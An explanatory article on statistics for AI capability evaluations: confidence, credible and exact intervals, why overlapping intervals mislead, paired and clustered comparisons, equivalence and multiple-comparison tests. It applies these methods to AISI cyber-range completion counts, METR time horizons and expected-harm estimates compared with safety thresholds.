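# Overlapping uncertainty intervals when risk and capability estimates are compared with decision thresholds

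## Estimates, uncertainty intervals and thresholds

AI developers and government institutes test advanced models for capabilities that could cause serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help. They compare the results with decision thresholds, which are values or described levels of capability or risk that trigger a stated duty or safeguard when crossed. A test result is only an estimate because it comes from a limited number of trials, and repeating them would usually give a somewhat different number. Statisticians express this uncertainty as an interval around the estimate. Decisions become difficult when the interval includes the threshold, or when two models must be ranked and their intervals overlap.

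In a real test, a model completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Suppose its developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that succeeds at least half the time. The 30% estimate is below that threshold, but the usual 95% interval runs from about 7% to about 65%, so the ten attempts don't show whether the model's true success rate reaches it. An estimate whose interval contains the threshold is a straddling estimate. Treating a model as below the threshold when it is above is a false clearance, and the opposite mistake is a false alarm.

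### The 32-step network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built the test behind that result, called "The Last Ones". It is a cyber range, a simulated computer network with planted weaknesses in which an AI agent can attempt a whole attack. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the network has 4 subnets and about 20 hosts, and the attack has 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must map the network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reverse-engineer software. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups this work into 9 milestones. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens, the small units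 of text that a model reads and writes. Nobody defends the network, and the agent is not penalized for setting off security alerts.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete run of the range. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished before, so the count for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps over ten attempts, is 0 of 10. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's testing, gives AISI's result as 1 of 10. The two GPT-5.5 figures may come from different batches of attempts, and chance alone can produce a gap of that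 size between batches of ten.

More counts followed in the summer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), working with AISI, found that Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI completed the range in 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 and 7 of 10 for the most capable models tested earlier. Anthropic lists AISI's range testing among the cyber evaluations of Claude Opus 5. The blogger onyxdigital, in *It was in the system card*, reports the result from that model's card as 8 of 10, but this figure is second-hand.

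### From ten attempts to an interval

An estimate is a value, computed from data or judgement, that stands for a true value nobody observes directly. Here the true value is the share of attempts the model would complete if AISI could run unlimited attempts on the same range, with the same tools and token limit. It is not the chance that an attack on a real company would succeed. Sampling error is the gap between the estimate and the true value that arises because AISI ran only ten attempts, and the standard error is its typical size. For a success rate $p$ estimated from $n$ independent attempts, the standard error is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which for 3 successes in 10 attempts is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/10} \approx 0.145$.

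A common shortcut takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10 trials, this gives 0.02 to 0.58. The shortcut works well with many trials and rates away from 0 and 1, and badly otherwise. For 0 successes in 10 trials, the computed standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, even though ten failures don't prove that the model can never succeed. A milder form of this problem appears in the GPT-5.5 card, where OpenAI quotes AISI's score on expert-level cyber tasks as 90.5% ± 12.9%, a range that extends past 100% to 103.4%.

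The exact interval for a proportion, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson introduced in 1934, avoids this by working from the probabilities of the counts. For 3 of 10, the lower end is the true rate at which 3 or more successes would happen 2.5 percent of the time, which is 0.067. The upper end is the true rate at which 3 or fewer successes would happen 2.5 percent of the time, which is 0.65. For 0 of 10, the lower end is 0, and the upper end is the rate $p$ at which ten failures in a row have probability 0.025. That probability is $(1-p)^{10}$, so $p$ is about 0.31.

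| Model and report | Completed | Estimate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (April 2026) | 0 of 10 | 0.0 | 0 to 0.31 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.003 to 0.45 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI's system card) | 1 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.003 to 0.45 |
| GPT-5.5 (AISI, May 2026) | 3 of 10 | 0.3 | 0.07 to 0.65 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 | 0.3 | 0.07 to 0.65 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint (May 2026) | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.26 to 0.88 |
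| Claude Opus 5 (second-hand) | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.44 to 0.97 |

These intervals are wide partly by design. Because counts move in whole steps, no procedure of this type can give exactly 95 percent coverage at every true rate, and Clopper and Pearson chose to cover too often rather than too rarely. Most of the width comes from having only ten attempts. Even 8 successes in 10 attempts would give an interval that includes the invented threshold of one half. Had the model completed 30 of 100 attempts, the estimate would still be 0.3, but the exact interval would run from 0.21 to 0.40. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so an interval about a third as wide takes ten times as many attempts. The expense is not always prohibitive. At the roughly 85 dollars that AISI gives for one full run of Claude Opus 4.6, a hundred runs would cost about 8,500 dollars, not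 counting staff and computers for the range itself.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Ten fresh runs of one checkpoint on one range meet these assumptions reasonably well. The resulting interval applies only to that range, and adding runs does not extend it to other networks.

### Confidence, credible and expert-given ranges

The "95%" of a confidence interval describes the method that produced it. If many teams each ran ten attempts and computed an exact interval, at least 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true rate. Any single interval either contains the true rate or does not, so it is a mistake, though a very common one, to read 0.07 to 0.65 as a 95 percent probability that the true rate lies in that range. It is also a mistake to expect 95 percent of future results to fall inside the interval.

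A 95% credible interval can, however, be read as having a 95% probability of containing the true rate. To calculate one, the analyst must first choose a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each possible rate was before the test, and then update it with the data. With a flat prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, 3 successes in 10 give a 95% credible interval of 0.11 to 0.61 and a probability of 0.11 that the true rate exceeds one half. An analyst who gave weight to the earlier models' failures on the same range would start from a prior tilted toward low rates and correctly calculate lower numbers from the same ten attempts.

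Ranges given by experts may be neither of these, even though they look the same. A specialist who gives a 90% range is stating a degree of belief, and the range's usefulness depends on whether that specialist's 90% ranges contain the truth about nine times in ten. Estimates of harm are often similar, even when they draw on data. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a baseline estimate that cybercrime costs the world about 500 billion dollars a year, with a 90% "confidence interval" of 100 billion to 1 trillion. The estimate is based on victim surveys from Britain and the United States, scaled up to the globe, and on figures for security spending. Much of such a range comes from choices about what to include and how to scale, and it is hard to see what repeating the study many times would mean. Anterola and colleagues treat the figure as an order-of-magnitude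 anchor, which seems right.

Some shaded bands show the spread of results rather than an interval for a true value. In its plots of progress through The Last Ones, AISI shades the region between the worst and best runs at each level of token use. Extra runs can widen that band but never narrow it, whereas they tend to narrow a confidence interval. AISI's bands do show sampling error for a different measure, the length of cyber task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. AISI produces these bands with a bootstrap. It randomly resamples tasks and runs from its results a thousand times, recomputes the estimate each time, and shades the central 50 and 95 percent of the estimates.

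### Tests, and the two questions they answer

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, such as "This model completes the range at most half the time", which the tester rejects only if the data would be surprising were it true. The significance level is the risk the tester accepts of rejecting a true null hypothesis, conventionally 5 percent. A one-sided test checks for a difference in one direction (is the rate above one half?), and a two-sided test checks for a difference in either direction (is the rate different from one half?). Intervals are closely related to tests. For example, the exact interval for 3 of 10 contains exactly the rates that a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, with 2.5 percent on each side, would not reject.

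Power is the chance that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true, and it can be low with only ten attempts. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model can never complete the range, so that one success refutes it. A model with a true success rate of 1 in 10 would still fail all ten attempts about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), so the power against that alternative is only about 65 percent. Failing to reject the null hypothesis therefore does not show that it is true, and 0 successes in 10 attempts is weaker evidence that the model cannot complete the range than it may appear.

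Testers use such data to judge whether one estimate is larger than another or larger than a fixed threshold, and the GPT-5.5 card contains both kinds of comparison. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% ± 15.9% on single attempts and its predecessor GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% ± 19.2%. AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on its narrow tasks, though within the margin of error. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI sets its "High" threshold at the equivalent of a performant mid-career research engineer, and it concluded from its evaluations that it could rule out this level for GPT-5.5.

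When two models are compared, both estimates have sampling error. The comparison depends on the error of the difference between them, so two models with overlapping intervals may still differ clearly. When one model is compared with a threshold, all the statistical uncertainty comes from that model's estimate, because the threshold has no sampling error. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other. A model can be clearly better than its predecessor and still be well below the threshold, and it can be impossible to rank two models that are both far above it.

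### What a threshold does

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies committed to setting thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), the companies also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Developers carry out this commitment through published safety frameworks, which specify in advance the measures they will take if a threshold is crossed. OpenAI, for example, treated GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards for that level. Thresholds in law similarly determine which models or risks create legal duties for the developer.

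Thresholds measure different things, so the uncertainty in comparing an estimate with a threshold also differs. A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act uses one to select models for closer scrutiny. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, describes compute as relatively easy to measure but an imperfect proxy for risk, because better algorithms make it possible to train dangerous models with less computation. It recommends using compute as a first filter at most.

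A risk threshold limits the estimated likelihood and size of the harm itself, as aviation regulators do when they cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Those regulators can draw on long records of failures, which don't exist for AI. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may suggest only a very broad plausible range, rather than help to draw a clear line. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Anterola and colleagues summarise them, nevertheless require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, defined by death or serious injury to more than 50 people or damage above one billion dollars.

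Capability thresholds lie between the two and are the most common kind in safety frameworks. Each describes an ability that would make a model dangerous without safeguards. The "High" cyber level in OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to cyber operations, for instance by automating them end to end "against reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale", and Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore meet OpenAI's description without triggering DeepMind's.

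Neither wording contains a number that a count such as 3 of 10 could exceed, so somebody has to decide which test stands in for the described capability and what score on it counts as crossing the threshold. Anterola and colleagues regard The Last Ones as the best public proxy for the autonomous attack capability that cyber thresholds describe, but they say it does not directly estimate success in real cybercrime. The Frontier Model Forum lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold among the questions that still need research.

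## When two overlapping intervals still show a difference

People who compare two models on a chart often wrongly conclude from overlapping 95% intervals that the data show no difference. Cumming (2009), in *Inference by eye*, reports that Nathaniel Schenker and Jane Gentleman found more than 60 articles in health science journals that had judged significance by whether intervals overlapped.

### Why overlap is the wrong test

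Take two independent estimates, $\hat a$ and $\hat b$, where $\hat a$ is the higher, with standard errors $SE_a$ and $SE_b$. Each 95% interval extends $z = 1.96$ standard errors to either side of its estimate. The intervals separate only when

$$\hat a - \hat b > z\,(SE_a + SE_b).$$

A test of the difference uses the standard error of $\hat a - \hat b$ itself. The variances (squared standard errors) of independent estimates add up, so the test finds a difference when

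$$\hat a - \hat b > z\sqrt{SE_a^2 + SE_b^2}.$$

The square root is always smaller than the sum, just as the longest side of a right-angled triangle is shorter than the other two sides together. The overlap rule in effect allows for the higher estimate being far too high while the lower one is far too low. Independent errors rarely combine this way, so the rule requires too large a gap.

With equal standard errors, two 95% intervals separate only when the estimates are more than 3.92 standard errors apart, but a gap of 2.77 is enough for a test at the usual 5 percent level. If the true values were equal, a gap of 3.92 or more would occur with a probability (p-value) of about 0.006, so waiting for the intervals to separate amounts to testing at about the 0.6 percent level. For touching intervals to match a 5 percent test, each must extend only 1.386 standard errors on either side of its estimate,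 which makes it an 83.4% interval. *Contrasting Diversity Values* reports simulations that agree with this. In a typical setting with 10,000 repetitions, 95% intervals overlapped 99.5 percent of the time and 84% intervals 95.4 percent of the time, close to what the formulas give when there is no true difference.

The two rules agree more closely as one standard error shrinks relative to the other. They coincide when an estimate is compared with a fixed threshold, which has no sampling error, so checking whether the estimate's interval contains the threshold is a valid test.

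*Overlapping Confidence Intervals and Statistical (In)Significance* (Yasenov, 2022) retells an example from Schenker and Gentleman with proportions of 0.56 and 0.44, each with a standard error of 0.0351, which implies 200 observations per group. The separate 95% intervals, 0.49 to 0.63 and 0.37 to 0.51, overlap. But the difference of 0.12 has a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.22, which excludes zero (standard error 0.0496, p-value about 0.016).

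Readers who have only a chart can roughly estimate the p-value from the overlap. Cumming compares the overlap with the average length of the two overlapping arms, where an arm is the distance from an estimate to one end of its interval. For two independent means with 95% intervals, an overlap of up to about half the average arm corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05 or less, and no overlap corresponds to about 0.01 or less. He found these rules accurate enough when both samples have at least 10 observations and neither arm is more than twice as long as the other. Similar rules worked for proportions over a broad range of cases. In Schenker and Gentleman's example, the overlap is about a quarter of the average arm, which correctly suggests a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05.

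The rules fail if the bars aren't 95% intervals. Many charts show one standard error on each side, and two such bars that just touch correspond to a p-value of 0.16. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a gap of about one standard error between them.

Some statisticians would rather change the error bars so that readers can correctly judge a difference by whether the bars overlap. In *Comparative Confidence Intervals*, Corotto recommends intervals built for this purpose, either alongside or in place of conventional error bars. Cumming discusses a similar proposal by Warren Tryon and objects that most readers will mistake an 83.4% interval for a 95% one and think the estimate more precise than it is. Printing the interval for the difference avoids this problem and takes only one more line for two models.

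### Comparing counts from the 32-step attack

Fisher's exact test suits the counts from AISI's cyber range because each model had only ten attempts. The later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed it in none. If the two models were equally capable, the six completions would be equally likely to be any six of the twenty attempts. There are 38,760 ways to choose six attempts out of twenty, and in 210 of them all six belong to Mythos Preview, which gives a probability of 0.0054. Adding the equally unlikely case in which all six belong to Opus 4.6 gives a p-value of 0.011. The exact 95% intervals still overlap, because Mythos Preview's starts at 0.26 and Opus 4.6's ends at 0.31.

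Like the exact interval, Fisher's test is conservative with small samples. The mid-p variant counts only half the probability of the observed result, so it is less conservative.

| Completed runs, ten attempts each | Fisher p-value | Mid-p value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 against 0 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| 6 against 1 | 0.057 | 0.03 |
| 6 against 2 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 6 against 3 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 3 against 0 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

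In a case study of two releases from April 2026, Anterola and colleagues write that Mythos Preview "substantially exceeds" GPT-5.5 on this range, with 6 of 10 completions against 2 of 10. They cite OpenAI's system card for the count of 2, but the card gives 1 of 10. AISI later reported 3 of 10. Under Fisher's test, the difference between the models is not significant at the 5 percent level for any of these three counts. Under the mid-p test, it is significant only for the count of 1.

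Mythos Preview may well be the better model. With flat priors, the probability that its true completion rate is higher is about 0.96 if GPT-5.5 completed two runs, and about 0.90 if it completed three. The word "substantially" is harder to defend. For 6 completed runs against 2, Robert Newcombe's interval for the difference between two proportions runs from −0.02 to 0.67, so the lead could be negligible or very large. Anterola and colleagues also list an average of 22 completed steps for each model, so the other measure from the same range shows no gap. Their larger argument still holds, because it depends only on both models sometimes finishing the attack. If the true rates were 0.6 and 0.3, a tester would need between 40 and 50 attempts per model for an 80 percent chance of finding the difference.

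The table also shows a mistake that is easy to make when several models share a baseline, which is to infer that one model is better than another because only one of them is significantly better than the baseline. Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern published a well-known paper on this error in 2006. Mythos Preview, with 6 completions, is significantly better than Opus 4.6, while GPT-5.5, with AISI's count of 3, is not. A claim that Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5 needs a direct test of those two models, and comparing 6 with 3 gives a p-value of 0.37.

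### Paired comparisons on the same tasks

So far the two estimates have been independent. But most benchmarks give every model the same questions, and a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for others. If the benchmark happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall and the difference between them changes much less. A paired comparison uses this by calculating the difference on each question and then the standard error of the mean difference.

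Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula. For models A and B with scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ on the same $n$ questions, the variance of the difference between the average scores is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s_A - \bar s_B) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_A) + \mathrm{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{n}.$$

The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same questions, and subtracting it makes the standard error smaller. In terms of the correlation $r$ between the two models' scores, the standard error is

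$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}.$$

With equal standard errors, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference. (In a worked example with this correlation, Miller states a reduction of one third, but his own formula gives one half.)

An invented example shows how much pairing results by task can matter. Two models attempt the same 100 tasks. Model A solves 60 and model B solves 50, so their separate 95% intervals are about 0.50 to 0.70 and 0.40 to 0.60, which overlap by almost half their width. An analyst who treats the results as independent gets a difference of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.07 and a p-value of about 0.15. Now suppose both models solved 48 of the tasks, A alone solved 12, B alone solved 2, and neither solved the other 38. The paired standard error is 0.036, and the 95% interval for the difference is 0.03 to 0.17, which excludes zero.

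McNemar's test supports the same conclusion, using only the 14 of 100 tasks on which the models disagreed. If the models were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to favor A as B. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction, would then have a probability of 0.013. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that runs McNemar's test and other paired tests from a table of results for each question.

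Miller illustrates pairing with two fictional models on MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 mathematics questions. They score 65.5 and 63.0 percent, each with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, and their separate intervals just overlap. If the results are treated as independent, the interval for the 2.5-point difference is roughly 0.6 to 4.4. Pairing them, with a correlation of 0.5, narrows it to 1.2 to 3.8. On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming questions, the model that scored lower on MATH leads by 3.1 points, but even the paired interval includes zero, running from 7.2 points in that model's favor to 1.0 in the other's.

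When results are paired, two 95% intervals that don't overlap still indicate a difference, at least when the analyst makes only that one comparison. This is because the standard error of a difference can't exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors, whatever the correlation. Overlapping intervals are even less informative for paired results than for unpaired ones, because a chart of separate intervals doesn't show the correlation. Cumming's rules for reading overlap therefore don't apply to paired results. Pairing can't help with the 32-step attack, because each model's ten attempts are repeated runs of a single task, so one model's attempts can't be matched with another's.

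### Questions that come in groups

The formulas above treat questions as independent draws, which can make an estimate look more precise than it is. In DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, 9,622 questions refer to only 588 passages. A model that misreads one passage may get every question about it wrong. Clustered standard errors account for this by treating the passage as the independent unit and adding the covariance between questions on the same passage.

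For Anthropic models on DROP, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points without clustering and 1.34 points with it. The clustered error is about what 1,000 independent questions would give, instead of nearly 10,000. If two models had these standard errors and differed by 2 points, an unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.001 without clustering and about 0.29 with it. The effect varies a good deal between benchmarks. On RACE-H, another reading test, clustering raised the standard error only from 0.46 to 0.51 points.

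For a paired comparison, the analyst combines both corrections. If $d_{i,c}$ is the difference between the models on question $i$ in group $c$, and $\bar d$ is the average difference, then

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (d_{i,c} - \bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum adds the deviations within a passage before squaring them, so the standard error is larger when the passage's questions favor the same model than when their deviations cancel out.

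Repeated attempts at a task also form a group. Twenty tasks with ten attempts each do not give 200 independent results if the aim is to learn about tasks of that kind.

### GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks

Pairing and grouping both matter for the 50% time horizon, one of the most widely cited measures of AI capability. The research nonprofit METR (2026) estimates how long a task must be, measured by the time a skilled human would take, for a model to have a predicted 50% chance of success. In January 2026 it reported 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 (95% interval 117 to 480) and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (170 to 729). Each model's estimate lies inside the other's interval.

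METR used the same suite of 228 tasks for both models, so the errors in their estimated horizons are related. Another set of tasks might have been harder for both models and lowered both horizons. But METR calculates each model's interval independently, as it explained in March (METR, 2026). For each model, a new bootstrap resamples groups of similar tasks, then tasks within those groups, then attempts. The resulting intervals account for the grouping of tasks but contain no information about the covariance between models.

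The published intervals can still be used to show how much the comparison depends on the missing correlation between the errors in the two estimates. The intervals are roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, where they imply standard errors of about 0.36 for GPT-5 and 0.37 for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's horizon is 1.5 times as long as GPT-5's, and given these standard errors, the uncertainty of that ratio depends on the correlation.

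| Assumed correlation between the errors | 95% interval for the ratio of horizons | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 to 4.1 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 to 3.1 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 to 2.4 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 to 2.1 | 0.01 |

The difference becomes significant at the 5 percent level once the correlation exceeds about 0.84. The two published intervals are the same whatever the correlation, so readers can't determine the ranking from them alone. A paired bootstrap could supply the missing information. In each round, the analyst would draw one set of tasks, recalculate both horizons from it and record their ratio. METR publishes its code and data, so outsiders could do this too.

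We can't assume that the correlation is high. In a note on the measure's limits, one of the method's main developers at METR (2026) wrote that correlated performance makes the error bars for comparisons between models "a bit smaller". He added that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best. After the January figures came out, METR also corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. On this evidence, Opus 4.5 is more likely than not to have the longer horizon, but a stronger claim would require the paired calculation.

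METR did find differences with paired tests when it moved to new testing software and ran five models on the same older set of tasks under both systems. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes (49 to 171) under the old software and 78 minutes (39 to 150) under the new. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes (4.2 to 18.1) under the old software and 6.0 minutes (2.8 to 12.4) under the new. Each model's two intervals overlap heavily, yet paired tests on the task scores showed significantly better performance under the old software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, a larger change than o3's, but the paired test showed no significant difference.

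Part of the explanation is that METR's intervals include uncertainty about which tasks were drawn. When an analyst compares two testing systems on one fixed set of tasks, the only uncertainty comes from variation between runs, which METR notes its intervals overstate. An analyst comparing models also needs a narrower interval to tell which does better on these particular tasks than to generalize to similar tasks.

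### No difference shown, or shown to be equal

AISI's counts for the first Mythos Preview checkpoint and for GPT-5.5 are both 3 of 10, but this is weak evidence that the models are equally capable on the range. The 95% interval for the difference in completion rates, by Newcombe's method, runs from −0.36 to 0.36, so the data are compatible with one model's true rate being 36 percentage points above the other's.

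Equality therefore needs its own test. Since no experiment can show that a difference is exactly zero, the tester first sets an equivalence margin, the largest difference that everyone agrees is unimportant. The tester then usually runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that model A is better by the margin or more, and one of the hypothesis that it is worse by the margin or more. If both tests reject their hypotheses at the 5% level, the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin, and the tester can call the models equivalent.

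An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. In an ordinary test, a tester with little data will usually find no difference, so a developer who wants to report that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one could benefit from testing less. In an equivalence test, too little data leads to a failure to show equivalence, so the developer needs a larger sample. For the two models with 3 completions each, the 90% interval for the difference is −0.31 to 0.31, much wider than a margin of 0.1. If both true rates were 0.3, each model would need about 360 attempts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within that margin.

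A non-inferiority test needs only one of the two one-sided tests. In medicine, researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. For dangerous capabilities the direction changes, because the concern is that the new model is better at causing harm. A developer who wants to rely on safeguards designed for an earlier model would need to show that the new model's capability exceeds the old one's by less than the margin. The result depends on the margin, which should be chosen by judging harm rather than by statistics. A developer who chooses it after seeing the results can make it wide enough for almost any two models to pass.

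Tryon's proposal, as Cumming describes it, allows three verdicts: different, equivalent and undetermined. Real data can produce all three. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six small open models on the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. The table below uses the study's paired standard errors and an invented equivalence margin of 3 percentage points.

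| Comparison | Difference (points) | 95% interval | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 over Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 7.8 | 3.2 to 7.4 | Different |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat over Yi-6B | 0.1 | −2.5 to 2.8 | −2.1 to 2.3 | Equivalent |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 over Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 2.3 | −0.3 to 5.0 | 0.1 to 4.6 | Undetermined |

An ordinary test would have found no significant difference in either Qwen comparison, although the evidence supports different actions. Someone choosing between Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and Yi-6B can ignore accuracy on these questions, while someone choosing between Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 might want to test further. With a margin of 2 points, the comparison between Qwen and Yi would also be undetermined.

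Two models can also be both different and equivalent, if the sample is large enough to detect a difference smaller than the margin. Miller's fictional MATH result would be an example if the margin had been set at 5 points, because its interval of 1.2 to 3.8 points excludes zero but falls within the margin. It would then be sensible to report that one model is better by an amount too small to matter.

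### Comparing several models at once

Six models form 15 pairs, so testing every pair at the 5 percent level gives 15 chances of a false finding. The probability of at least one false finding is the family-wise error rate. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models, which form six pairs, on 400 shared questions. Across 2,000 simulations, the family-wise error rate of uncorrected tests was 19 percent. It would have been about 26 percent for six independent tests, and was lower here because the pairs have models in common.

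The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so with 15 pairs, a difference is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/15, or about 0.0033. In the simulation with six pairs, the correction reduced the family-wise error rate to 4 percent. Holm's method controls the same error rate and can find more differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next smallest with 0.05/14, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

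On the real data from the six models, paired tests without correction found differences in 5 of the 15 pairs. Three remained significant after both Bonferroni's and Holm's corrections. The fourth-smallest p-value was 0.009, above the 0.0042 that Holm's method required at that step. When Mandujano Reyes analyzed the same answers with a mixed-effects model, another defensible method, one of the three pairs missed the Bonferroni limit with a p-value of 0.0034. The study is by a single researcher and its models are far behind the current frontier, but neither fact affects the arithmetic.

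The overlap rule does much worse on these results, because only one of the 15 pairs, the top and bottom models, has 95% intervals that don't overlap. Someone applying the rule to the chart would have missed two differences that remained significant even after the strict correction. The paired and unpaired tests both gave 5 significant pairs in this dataset, but pairing reduced the standard error of a typical difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3.

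Larger benchmarks don't remove the problem. Chandrahas took nine models from a published table of scores on MMLU, an older benchmark with 14,042 questions, and compared all 36 pairs. After Holm's correction, 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By the usual formula, all three would have been significant at the 5 percent level without the correction. The models' answers to individual questions were not public, so Chandrahas had to use unpaired tests. Paired tests would probably have found more of the gaps between neighbors significant.

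Corrected comparisons also yield an interval for each model's rank. The best rank a model could have is one more than the number of models shown to be better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number shown to be worse. For the six models, the three differences that survived correction give these ranges:

| Model | Accuracy (percent) | Rank by score | Interval for the rank |
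|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 29.1 | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 27.8 | 2 | 1 to 5 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 27.1 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 25.5 | 4 | 1 to 6 |
| Yi-6B | 25.3 | 5 | 2 to 6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 23.8 | 6 | 3 to 6 |

Four of the six models could be the best, and four could be the worst. A leaderboard that prints only the ranks from 1 to 6 does not show this.

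Correction sets a stricter limit, which makes the tester more likely to miss a real difference. Benjamini and Hochberg's method is a milder alternative that limits the expected share of false findings among the reported differences. It would keep all five differences when applied to the p-values in the six-model study. A tester who specifies a single comparison in advance needs no correction for the others.

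This also matters for the 32-step attack. The counts given earlier cover six models and checkpoints, or 15 possible pairs. If someone searched all the pairs for differences, the difference between Mythos Preview's 6 completions and Opus 4.6's 0 (p = 0.011) would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction. Only the difference between Claude Opus 5, with 8 of 10 reported second-hand, and Opus 4.6, with 0 of 10, would be (p = 0.0007). But if AISI had planned from the start to compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, the p-value of 0.011 would not need correcting.

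## Ranking risk estimates that rest on judgement

AISI can measure a model's completion rate on a cyber range more precisely by running more attempts. Analysts cannot do the same for the harm a model will cause after release, because the release happens once and the harm has not happened yet. They estimate that harm from several inputs, many of them judgements. Ranking two such estimates depends less on sample size than on which assumptions they share.

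### How analysts build an estimate of harm

The usual formula multiplies three inputs for each type of attack:

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

$N$ is the number of attempts per year, $P$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ is the average harm per success. Their product is the expected harm, the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes. To find the harm that AI adds, the analyst subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI and sums over the types of attack.

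Anterola and colleagues apply this to cybercrime by people using a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and $4 million of harm per success. They also assume that AI adds 10% more attempts, or 5,000 a year, and that these succeed with a probability of 0.6, based on Mythos Preview completing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The added harm is then 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Across ten types of attack, the estimated total is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public API.

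Only two of the ten success probabilities come from a test. Varying the success rate across the exact 95% interval for 6 of 10, from 0.26 to 0.88, would move the total only between about 58 and 76 billion dollars. Anterola and colleagues describe the remaining AI inputs as their own priors, chosen to illustrate the method, and warn against using them for release decisions without independent validation. The total would still be about 50 billion dollars for a model that never completed the range, because they assume that AI increases phishing, fraud and common malware regardless.

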